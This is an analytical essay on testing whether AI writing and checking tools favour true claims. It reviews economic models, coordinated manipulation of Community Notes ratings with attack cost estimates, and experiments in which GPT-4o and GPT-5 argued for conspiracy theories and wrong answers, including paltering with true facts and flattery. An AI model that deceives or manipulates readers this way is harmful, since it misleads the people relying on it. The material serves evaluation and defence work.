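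To keep liars out without driving honest writers away, the charge must be more than 20% of the label's value to a liar and less than 90% of its value to an honest writer. No charge can do both if the label is worth over 4.5 times as much to the liar as to the honest writer. That is quite possible when a factory facing a lawsuit is arguing with a local resident. A limit of two drafts would also help if the liar can't easily open another account.

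The figures in the table depend on drafts passing or failing independently. That is plausible if the checker reacts mainly to wording, but not if it catches the falsehood itself. A citation checker, for example, will reject an invented measurement however the writer phrases it. Here are three checkers that each pass 20% of false first drafts:

| How the checker treats false claims | Through after 1 draft | After 5 | After 10 |
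|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft has a 20% chance | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| Half the claims always fail, and drafts of the rest have a 40% chance | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| One claim in five always passes, and the rest always fail | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A test with one draft per claim can't distinguish between them. A liar facing the checker in the bottom row has to switch to a different falsehood, which may be less useful.

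Independence can also fail in the liar's favour. If the checker explains each rejection, as a write mode does, later drafts should be more likely to pass. Suppose the chance of passing starts at 20% and rises by ten percentage points with each draft. A false claim then gets through within five drafts in 93% of cases. Removing the explanations would also deprive honest writers of help in correcting mistakes.

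### What economists predict when checking gets cheaper

Economists have long studied persuasion by people who know more than their audience. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that sellers who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them will disclose everything.

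Suppose ten sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10, which they can prove for free. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so sellers whose products are 6 or higher do better by proving their quality. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 3, and those with 4 and 5 speak up. This continues until only the worst seller, who gains nothing from disclosure, is still silent, so buyers treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

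Easier checking would help true claims a great deal if it made the world more like this model. But the argument assumes that no false report goes undetected, that proving a claim takes no money or effort, and that buyers assume the worst when a seller is silent. Buyers must also be able to tell when a seller is holding something back. Milgrom points out that this amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." Newspaper readers rarely know what records a factory has, so they may not notice that any are missing.

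Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This resembles paltering. If the factory has 40 studies and cites the best three, a reader who knows about the other 37 can make allowances, but one who thinks there are only three will be misled. A tool that finds and summarises the missing studies would help the misled reader more than one that confirms the three citations.

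In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) models a sender who can lie but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, such as how safe a product is, and wants the reader to think it is higher. In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The reader expects this and discounts the claim, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than they are. Senders with the highest numbers run out of higher claims to make, so they all claim the maximum and the reader can't tell them apart.

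In Kartik's worked example, all numbers are equally likely and the cost of lying is *k* times the square of the exaggeration. If the sender wants the reader to act as though the number were 0.25 higher, the equations give these results:

| Intensity of lying cost (*k*) | Senders whose true number the reader can work out | Largest exaggeration among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 0.25 | 28% | 0.57 |
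| 1 | 66% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.025 |

Higher lying costs therefore lead senders to reveal more and exaggerate less, though neither effect is ever complete. Easier checking helps in this way only if it raises lying costs. Kartik mentions random audits with penalties as one source of these costs. A checker that lets people retry without penalty may hardly raise *k* at all, even if it is accurate. The model also assumes that readers know the sender's motives and discount claims by the right amount. Readers who take claims at face value would be wrong by the full amount of the exaggeration.

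In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that better outside information can leave a reader worse off when senders have to pay to disclose evidence. For example, a resident who expects a fact-checking tool to inform the public anyway might not pay for a laboratory test of the river.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) separates the cost of saying something false from the cost of deceiving the reader. In its model, a higher cost of lying reduces the sender's bias, but the sender reveals everything only if lying costs are small or deception costs are large. A tool that checks individual sentences raises the cost of lying but does little to discourage misleading but true statements like the factory's.

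A detector's mix of errors matters as well as its overall accuracy. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) compares "aggressive" detectors, which raise alarms readily, with "conservative" ones. For a middle range of starting beliefs, senders told the truth more often against an aggressive detector. A builder who chooses the alarm threshold from a fixed set of claims will miss this deterrent effect.

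### How Community Notes scores agreement

X's Community Notes is the best case for testing these ideas on a real tool, because X publishes both the code and the ratings. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

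The model estimates every term on the right-hand side from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics. Viewpoints are positions on a single scale, which in practice mostly follows political leaning. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. A note's quality score is the part of its ratings that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. X generally displays a note only if this score is above about 0.40.

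In this simplified example, raters on one side have a viewpoint of −0.5 and those on the other side have +0.5. The overall mean and the raters' leniency add up to 0.34. The example leaves out a correction that pulls uncertain estimates towards zero.

| | Helpful ratings from one side | Helpful ratings from the other | Helpful overall | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0.16 |
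| Note B | 500 of 500 | 0 of 50 | 91% | 0.16 |
| Note C | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.56 |

Notes B and C are about equally popular, but only C passes the threshold. The 450 extra supporters don't help B, because the model attributes their support to their viewpoint. A group that only floods a note with votes from one side will therefore fail.

Few notes meet the requirement. Of the 1.85 million written by January 2025, 7.9% were rated helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. An adversary could do harm by getting a misleading note displayed or keeping an accurate one hidden.

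### How easily a group can fake agreement

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in this design. The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and contributors can choose which notes to rate. One group can therefore make the accounts it controls appear to hold opposing views, and the algorithm will treat their agreement as consensus. The weakness comes from the rating model itself rather than a programming error.

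Selvam and colleagues defined a note's manipulation resistance score as the smallest number of extra ratings that would push it above the threshold. They estimated this score for recent notes by running simulations on real ratings, without affecting the live site.

| Notes with a quality score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0% |
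| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The higher figures assume that the group's accounts can appear as extreme as real users. The lower ones use the narrower range of viewpoints that simulated accounts reached, so 7.0% is the safer estimate for the lower half. The group couldn't get the worst notes displayed, and notes already close to the threshold were the easiest to move. Some of these may be good notes that lacked ratings, so the table doesn't give the share of false notes that a group could get displayed. A similar attack could remove notes already on display, often with just a few ratings.

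The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's quality score. Builders of similar systems can check for such reversals before release, without recruiting adversaries.

Selvam and colleagues then estimated what an attack on one note would cost:

cost = model training + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of casting one)

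Training costs almost nothing. For ten ratings, each from a separate account, the total is $30.50 at $3 per account and 5 cents per rating. The estimate counts one month of upkeep per account, but accounts must be six months old before they can rate, so an attacker would also have to wait.

The formula is useful for comparing defences. X could raise the display threshold, but good notes would then appear later or not at all. Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive, but would also exclude some honest contributors. Selvam and colleagues instead increased the number of accounts needed per rating. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and its system now recalculates a note's score from those requested ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, X doesn't display the note.

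An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the cost would rise to about $3,000. Honest contributors would pay nothing extra, so the added cost would fall almost entirely on dishonest ones, as the repeated-drafts example requires. However, the hundredfold increase is calculated from the cost model, not measured in an attack on the new defence. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, which helped them get the defence into use before they published the weakness but also gives them an interest in how well it seems to work.

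### When bad raters become the consensus

Selvam and colleagues looked at single notes, whereas *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines what it would take to disable the whole algorithm. The researchers simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do directly with real notes.

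Some simulated raters marked down notes that deserved to appear. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. A coordinated group that targeted one side's notes needed about 20% of raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were almost unaffected. When raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a group as small as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

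A filter that removes unreliable raters made the failure sudden. It discards a person's ratings unless at least two thirds of them match the algorithm's own decisions. This works while bad raters are rare, but once there are enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings match and the filter stops removing them. A builder who tested the system with 3% bad raters, then 6%, might see little damage and wrongly expect the same at 12%.

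These results are less alarming for X than they may seem, because even a small percentage of its raters is a lot of people. The ratings that X had published by June 2025 came from about 1.15 million people, so 5% would be about 58,000 and 20% about 231,000, far more than the ten or so accounts in the attack on a single note. But the bad raters needn't be fake accounts, since ordinary partisans could behave this way without an organiser. A campaign against one side might also be visible, because the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%.

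*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes a defence that gives raters different amounts of influence. Its model multiplies a note's quality by a number that measures how closely each rater's ratings follow quality, after allowing for viewpoint. The current Community Notes core model in effect sets this number to 1 for everyone.

Goyal and colleagues found that the apparently simpler approach of trusting raters whose behaviour the model predicts well would give the most influence to strong partisans, who are very predictable. Their own measure avoids this and seems to capture a stable trait. Among people with at least 500 ratings, estimates from two random halves of their ratings had a correlation of 0.89.

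They tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the core model to reach the same accuracy, judged against each model's own later estimates. In simulated attacks by coordinated groups, the average squared change in the scores of targeted notes was 8% to 39% smaller.

The attackers in these simulations followed fixed strategies and did not adapt to the new rule. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build up a reputation with honest ratings and then exploit it on a few notes. A large enough group could also shift the quality estimates that determine everyone's reputation, much as bad raters defeated the filter in the simulations by Truong and colleagues. Under the proposal, new raters start with full influence. Making them earn it would give more protection, but good notes would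 probably appear more slowly.

### Safeguards outside the core algorithm

None of these three studies measures how well the complete live system resists attack. Goyal and colleagues compare their method with the core model alone, and Truong and colleagues add only the filter for unreliable raters. Selvam and colleagues calculate their resistance scores on the core model too, but they describe several other safeguards on X:

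- Software looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, and can discard their ratings.
- The system recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and some notes must then gather more ratings.
- A displayed note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- If many raters tag a note with a specific fault, such as unreliable sources, its threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

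The rule about both sides adds little protection here, because the fake accounts already appear to come from both. The search for similar rating patterns is a more serious obstacle. A group could spread the cost of its accounts over many notes, but each reuse makes the pattern easier to detect. The $30.50 estimate is therefore not a reliable measure of what a long campaign would cost. A displayed note also attracts ratings from honest contributors, who may vote it back down.

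Other omissions make the system look safer than it is. Selvam and colleagues used an approximate search, so the true number of ratings needed may be lower than they report. Attackers could also exploit the fault tags to take down accurate notes with fewer ratings. We can't tell from these studies whether the omissions together make the estimated risk too high or too low, but X could find out by running the same simulations with every safeguard switched on.

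### Which parameters a builder can measure

Critics object that such models can produce any result, depending on what the modeller assumes. The results of the economic models do range from complete honesty to no information at all. Truong and colleagues matched their simulation to X's data on the mix of ratings and how many ratings people give, but they had to try different values for polarisation and the number of bad raters. Their range of 5% to 20% partly reflects that uncertainty.

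But a builder can replace many of the assumptions with measurements:

| Parameter | How to measure it before release |
|---|---|
| Pass rates for first drafts | Submit matched true and false claims |
| The benefit of redrafting | Submit several drafts of each claim |
| The cost of an attempt | Record the time and money that paid deceivers spend |
| The effect of approval on belief | Show readers the same article with and without the label |
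| Readers' adjustment | Tell some readers that writers can retry as often as they like |

The benefit of redrafting is easy to measure, since an AI model can write the drafts. Suppose a builder submits ten drafts of each of 100 false claims, and about 20% of all drafts pass. If every draft has the same independent chance of passing, about 11 claims will fail all ten times. If half the claims always fail and drafts of the rest each have a 40% chance, about 50 will. If the checker always catches the same 80 claims, those 80 will. Even 30 claims would usually be enough to tell these cases apart.

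A builder still needs the no-tool group from the trials with paid deceivers, because watching what deceivers publish isn't enough to learn how the checker affects them. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) shows that a sender's preferences among ways of presenting information may not reveal whether the sender is worried about fact-checking.

Nobody can measure in advance how many liars will use the tool or how much they will have at stake, but the builder can publish a break-even point instead of a forecast. If the tool charges $10 per draft and 20% of drafts pass, lying pays when the label is worth more than $50. People who know the local factory can judge whether it has more than that to gain. The number of ratings needed to move a note is a similar threshold, and finding it doesn't require guessing how many groups will try.

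The builder can also test the model by measuring how deceivers behave when drafts cost $10, using it to predict how many drafts they will submit at $2, and then running the trial at that price with new people. If the prediction is badly wrong, the model is no guide to what will happen when drafts are free.

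## Whether true claims persuade better to begin with

Fees for redrafting, paid deceivers and models of adversaries all guard against people who argue well for false claims. Much of that effort would be unnecessary if such people usually lost. An arguer has a truth advantage if they persuade more people when their assigned claim is true than when it is false. The five views on testing disagree on two main points, one of which is how large and reliable that advantage is.

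According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a strong persuasive advantage for true claims would greatly reduce the danger from deceptive AI, especially if the advantage grew as arguments became more persuasive. AI models might even improve public debate by finding the best arguments for sound but unintuitive positions. If the advantage were weak or absent, models could find persuasive arguments for any position, which could lead to "a kind of epistemic chaos".

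A builder who expects true claims to persuade better to begin with can run a modest matched test and then release a tool that strengthens all arguments. A builder who expects no such advantage has to design the tool to help true claims more than false ones, and test it against a skilled liar.

Even if true claims persuade better to begin with, a tool that strengthens every argument equally can shrink their lead. Suppose honest writers convince 60% of readers and dishonest ones 50%, and the tool adds 0.8 to the log-odds of convincing a reader in both cases. Honest writers now convince 77% and dishonest ones 69%. The lead has fallen from 10 percentage points to 8, so the tool's differential balance is −2 points. A tool that mainly finds evidence could widen the lead and so have a positive balance, because a true claim usually has more evidence to find. There is no obvious reason to expect this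 of a tool that mainly polishes wording.

### Being believed and being persuasive

Most people expect true claims to be more persuasive than false ones. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia asked 1,011 Americans about three everyday conversations. In one, a car seller tells a buyer that no dog has ridden in the car, using the same words whether or not this is true. Across the three conversations, respondents expected honest speakers to be believed more often than liars, by 19 to 26 percentage points. But when students recorded real and invented news stories on video, viewers believed the real ones only 4 points more often.

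People rate true news as more accurate than false news, and Pfänder and Altay found a wide gap. But those ratings measure how plausible a claim seems, which depends partly on what readers already know, and they don't show how much an argument adds to that plausibility.

In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, participants gave 40,968 ratings of true and false statements about climate change. Without any persuasion technique, they rated true statements 1.26 points higher than false ones on the agreement scale. Persuasion techniques lowered agreement with true statements by 0.15 points and with false ones by about 0.04. True statements kept most of their lead, but the techniques reduced it by about 0.11 points.

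### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model can persuade people of falsehoods as easily as it can talk them out of falsehoods. They asked 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for the theory with a random half of the participants and against it with the other half. Each participant could send up to ten messages.

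The researchers ran the experiment three times. The first used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The second used the standard model with the same instructions. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued.

If a fall in belief counts as a gain for the truth, the tool's balance is the fall minus the rise:

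| Version of GPT-4o | People | Fall when it argued against | Rise when it argued for | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 12.1 points | 13.7 points | −1.6 |
| Standard | 814 | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | +1.0 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | 11.2 points | 4.8 points | +6.4 |

The first two balances are too small to distinguish from zero. Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference, because the standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the model without safeguards.

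In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in the intended direction when the model argued against the theory, but only 8% did when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced small shifts. A builder who cares mainly about large changes in belief would therefore see some advantage for true claims that the averages don't show.

The balance may also vary by subject. Among 43 people who chose the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, belief fell by 26.0 points or rose by 19.2. Among 56 who chose a theory about election manipulation, it fell by 5.6 points or rose by 13.6. These groups are too small to measure the balance reliably, but a builder shouldn't assume that one average applies to every topic.

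The design has two other weaknesses. Nobody rated a theory twice without talking to the model, so any general drift in belief would make one side look stronger than it was. Costello and colleagues also used conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little credible support, but participants chose their own, and not every conspiracy theory is false.

### Ratings and corrections

Participants liked the model better when it promoted a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against the theory. They also found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after conversations promoting the theory, and by 0.37 after conversations arguing against it. People rated the model about equally unbiased in both cases.

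One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model's arguments against those theories challenged their judgement. Whatever the reason, a builder who relied on user ratings to compare versions of a tool could choose the one that misleads people.

The new beliefs were easy to undo in the laboratory. After the final ratings, people in the conspiracy group read on a screen that the AI might have given them false information, then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, it fell by 14.6 points and ended about 3 points below where it had started.

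This correction had advantages that real corrections seldom have. It came within minutes, the researchers admitted the deception, and the correcting model could see the whole earlier conversation and the instructions behind it. A reader of the factory's article about the dead fish would have to come across a reply by chance, perhaps weeks later, and its writer wouldn't know which parts of the article had persuaded that reader.

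### What the instruction to be accurate changed

The third experiment is the best evidence here that a builder can design a tool to give true claims an advantage. One change to the instructions more than halved the model's power to promote conspiracy theories but hardly affected its power to argue against them.

Part of the change came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it made no proper attempt. Often it began by arguing for the theory, then argued against it as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points on average.

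The other 85% must have raised belief by about 8 points for the overall average to be 4.8. The paper reports that the effect in these conversations was 67% smaller than the standard model's, but 8 is about 67% of 11.9, so 67% appears to be the share of the effect that remained. So roughly half of the improvement came from weaker arguments, and the other half came from the model abandoning its side.

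Costello and colleagues also compared the two sides using only theories that the model would have argued either way. The balance was then +3.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 6.1. A plausible explanation is that true accounts have more good evidence behind them, so a rule against inventing evidence weakens the case for them less.

A builder who controls a tool's hidden instructions could easily add a rule like this. It wouldn't stop a liar from using a different model, and Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not a robust safeguard against determined users. The models in all three experiments are also old, so a builder would need to repeat the test on the tool's current model.

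### Questions with known answers

Jones and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about which conspiracy theories are false by using questions with known answers, mostly in physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. In four experiments, participants answered 30 such two-option questions and said how confident they were.

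They then got advice on five of the questions, usually in a conversation of up to five minutes. The researchers told each adviser to defend either the right answer or the wrong one. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

In 677 discussions from the pooled analysis, a participant began by disagreeing with an AI model. The model persuaded 81% of participants when it defended the right answer and 71% when it defended the wrong one. An adviser's record could affect how much people trusted it, so the analysis uses only discussions in which whether the adviser defended the right answer didn't depend on its record.

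That 10-point gap depended heavily on how sure people were. Jones and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results, which gives these estimates:

| Participant's confidence in their own answer | Persuaded when the AI was right | Persuaded when the AI was wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence made people much harder to talk out of a right answer, but only slightly harder to talk out of a wrong one. People who are confidently right may know something that lets them spot a bad argument. General expertise doesn't seem to be enough, because people who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion about it.

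This also helps explain the symmetry in the conspiracy experiments. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among unsure people either.

The advantage is therefore smallest when people don't know the answer, which is when they most need a reasoning tool and are likely to consult one. In these experiments, people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. A builder who tests a tool on subjects its readers know well will overestimate how much truth helps.

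Conversation may matter as well. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message that called one answer correct without giving reasons. Among people who got no feedback on their answers, this message persuaded 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures for conversations were 81% and 48%. This may be because people can notice flaws in a bad argument, but the message gave them no argument to examine. However, the gap between right and wrong claims in conversations was only 6 points on the first question alone, so this explanation needs a better test.

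### Better arguers and smaller advantages

The fourth experiment compared human and AI advisers. On the last question, for which the researchers chose the adviser's side at random, they persuaded these shares of participants:

| Adviser | Defending the right answer | Defending the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

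Replacing a person with GPT-5 added 13 points of persuasion for right answers and 30 for wrong ones, a balance of −17. With 263 participants, the margin of error is about 22 points either way, so the true balance could be zero or slightly positive. But Claude also added more persuasion for wrong answers than for right ones in the quiz with paid persuaders.

If this pattern is real, it contradicts the hope that truth's advantage will grow as arguments improve. Weak arguers may need the facts on their side, while strong arguers can make a good case for a true or a false claim. A tool that made everyone a strong arguer would then give the most help to people arguing for false claims.

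Human advisers had another handicap, because they did worst when defending wrong answers they didn't believe. Yet among advisers defending the right answer, those who had answered the question wrong themselves persuaded 74% of participants, compared with 56% for those who had answered it correctly. True claims seem able to persuade people even when the adviser doesn't believe them, though these figures come from small groups.

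An AI adviser's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered the participant in its first message. Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. But flattery doesn't make a case any stronger, and a writing assistant that suggested it would be offering it to honest and dishonest writers alike.

### When the liar gives up

Some of the advantage of true claims comes from models conceding, which they did almost only when defending wrong answers. Among people who started out disagreeing, models persuaded 71% when they kept to their side and 8% when they conceded.

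Only 12 of the 677 conversations in the pooled analysis included a concession. Removing them cut the overall advantage from about 10 points to about 8, which was just short of statistical significance. The link with confidence became slightly stronger, so concessions can't explain why confident people resisted falsehoods better.

Some falsehoods were hard to defend. Nearly half of the models' concessions came from a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The adviser on the wrong side had to argue that the starter would reach half its day-10 size on day 5, when the answer is day 9. The models made no concessions on 11 of the 30 questions.

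Newer models may concede less often. GPT-5 didn't concede once in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of its attempts to defend wrong answers to the same questions. A truth advantage that depends on models disobeying a liar will shrink as models get better at following instructions.

Users could still protect themselves if they learned to distrust a tool that had misled them. Jones and colleagues tested this by having a model defend either four right answers or four wrong ones, then argue against a right answer that the participant was very confident about. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the model persuaded 67% of them if it had defended right answers and 21% if it had defended wrong ones. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seldom get quick, reliable feedback on a disputed question,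 so builders can't count on users to notice a tool's bad record.

### True claims and true statements

In four experiments with 4,607 people, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025, *Truth over falsehood*) found that messages their writers intended to be truthful were more persuasive than messages intended to be false. People were also more willing to share the truthful ones.

*New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments in which researchers randomly told writers to use information they believed to be true, to use information they believed to be false, or to write whatever they liked. In two experiments, the writers had to produce messages that would persuade people of a claim, and in the other two, messages that would attract attention. The writers were people in one experiment of each kind and GPT-3.5 in the other.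 A separate group of people then rated the messages.

So Fay and colleagues varied whether the supporting material was true, while Costello and Jones varied whether the conclusion was true. The fish example has all four combinations:

| | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| True conclusion: the discharge killed the fish | The laboratory report | An exaggerated measurement |
| False conclusion: the heatwave killed the fish | A sound study of fish in another river | An invented water temperature |

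Fay and colleagues compared true material with false material and found that true material persuades better. False messages often made people believe the claim less, so a poor one can be worse than no message. The experiments with assigned sides compared true claims with false claims instead, and in most of them the arguer could use both true and false material.

These results don't conflict. A liar who learned from Fay and colleagues would stop inventing temperatures and look for real studies that point to the wrong conclusion. The writers in Fay and colleagues' false condition couldn't do this because they had to rely on information they thought was untrue. This made them weaker opponents than the factory's writer, who can mix real and invented evidence.

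Most people don't choose to lie even when they can. In Fay's study, readers rated persuasive messages from unrestricted writers almost as truthful as those from writers told to be accurate. A builder whose users are nearly all honest could give this finding some weight, but it doesn't reduce the damage that the few determined liars could do with the same tool.

Together, these studies don't support relying on a general advantage for true claims. True claims persuade better when readers already have good reason to be confident, when arguers can't invent evidence, and when liars argue badly or give up. A tool that strengthens all arguments could weaken the last of these advantages by helping unskilled liars argue better.

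### Misleading people with true statements

If false statements cause the harm, a builder could test a tool much more cheaply by checking each sentence it produces. An AI fact-checker can do this without recruiting any readers. Costello and colleagues had one score 95,705 claims from their conversations for accuracy, from 0 to 100. Here are its average scores next to the balances calculated earlier:

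| Version of GPT-4o | Accuracy when arguing against the theory | Accuracy when arguing for it | Balance in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 79 | 70 | −1.6 |
| Standard | 89 | 77 | +1.0 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 91 | 90 | +6.4 |

Checking each sentence for accuracy would show the biggest difference between the two sides in the standard model, which moved belief about equally in both directions. It would show almost no difference in the third version, where true claims had their clearest advantage. The accuracy scores do show that the instruction reduced false statements, but they don't measure how much each side persuaded people.

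Even in the quarter of conspiracy-side conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The model could pick out suspicious facts, leave out their context, or put two true statements side by side to suggest a false connection. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and they warn that fact-checkers can't flag a statement that is accurate.

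In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) tested the same problem with positive and negative news articles written by AI models. Each article had three versions: one used selected facts from mainstream reporting, one exaggerated, and one made things up. Lying strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than selected facts did. A filter that stopped every writer from lying might therefore leave readers just as misled.

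How much someone needs false statements to defend a wrong answer depends on the subject. On the physics and logic questions used by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer and 7% of those in which they defended a right one. Advisers of either kind relied on misleading statements alone in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A sentence checker would work well on such questions. Few true facts support a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, whereas someone defending a false theory about the assassination of President Kennedy can draw on many odd but true facts.

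Even on those questions, checking sentences would sometimes penalise the honest side. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the right answer. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants in such conversations may have reached the right answer for a bad reason.

Paltering is also hard to label. When two researchers coded the same conversations, they agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category. Their agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone who tries to fix a sentence checker by adding a score for "misleading" will have the same problem, because whether a statement misleads depends on what readers conclude from it.

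### When developers optimise for persuasion

Sentence checking is also useful because attempts to make AI more persuasive tend to make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models discuss 707 political positions with 76,977 people in the UK, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Most of these positions were matters of opinion, so the experiments can't measure a truth advantage, but they do show how efforts to make AI more persuasive affect its accuracy.

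The most effective instruction was for the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and techniques from door-to-door campaigning did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about half a point.

Models told to use facts made many more claims, and some became less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under the others, and the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

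Other changes had these effects, in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on transcripts of persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to make up information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

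The first two changes made models more persuasive and less accurate. The changes in persuasion in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, and across all the conditions, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. This was a mild test, though, because the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

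Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive methods. Opinions would move by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Each conversation would contain about 22 checkable claims, of which nearly seven (30%) would be inaccurate. In an average condition, a conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

Removing all seven inaccurate claims might reduce persuasion by only about 2 of the 15.9 points, since each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This estimate is rough because it relies on a correlation, but it is consistent with the finding that deliberate fabrication added nothing. About 16 accurate claims would remain, far more than in an average conversation, and a persuader could choose all of them from one side of the argument.

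### Scoring the belief left behind

A test of whether a tool helps true claims more than false ones should therefore score readers' final beliefs, such as what they think killed the fish.

Asking readers only about the conclusion may miss some of the damage. In the conspiracy experiments, arguing for one theory also raised belief in others that the conversation hadn't mentioned, and arguing against it lowered that belief. Testers should add questions about related claims, such as whether the factory's other discharges are safe. They should also record how confident readers were at the start and report the balance separately for confident and unsure readers, since the truth advantage can differ so much between them.

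When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained. If true and false beliefs fade at different rates, a balance measured five minutes after reading will be wrong a month later, so testers should ask at least some readers again later.

Scoring beliefs is expensive, because detecting a small change in the balance between true and false claims can take thousands of readers. Sentence checks cost far less and can run on every version of a tool. They can catch invented evidence early and help a builder understand a bad result. If belief in false claims rises along with the number of false statements, a citation checker may fix the problem. If the statements stay accurate but belief in false claims still rises, the tool needs a feature that finds what the writer left out.

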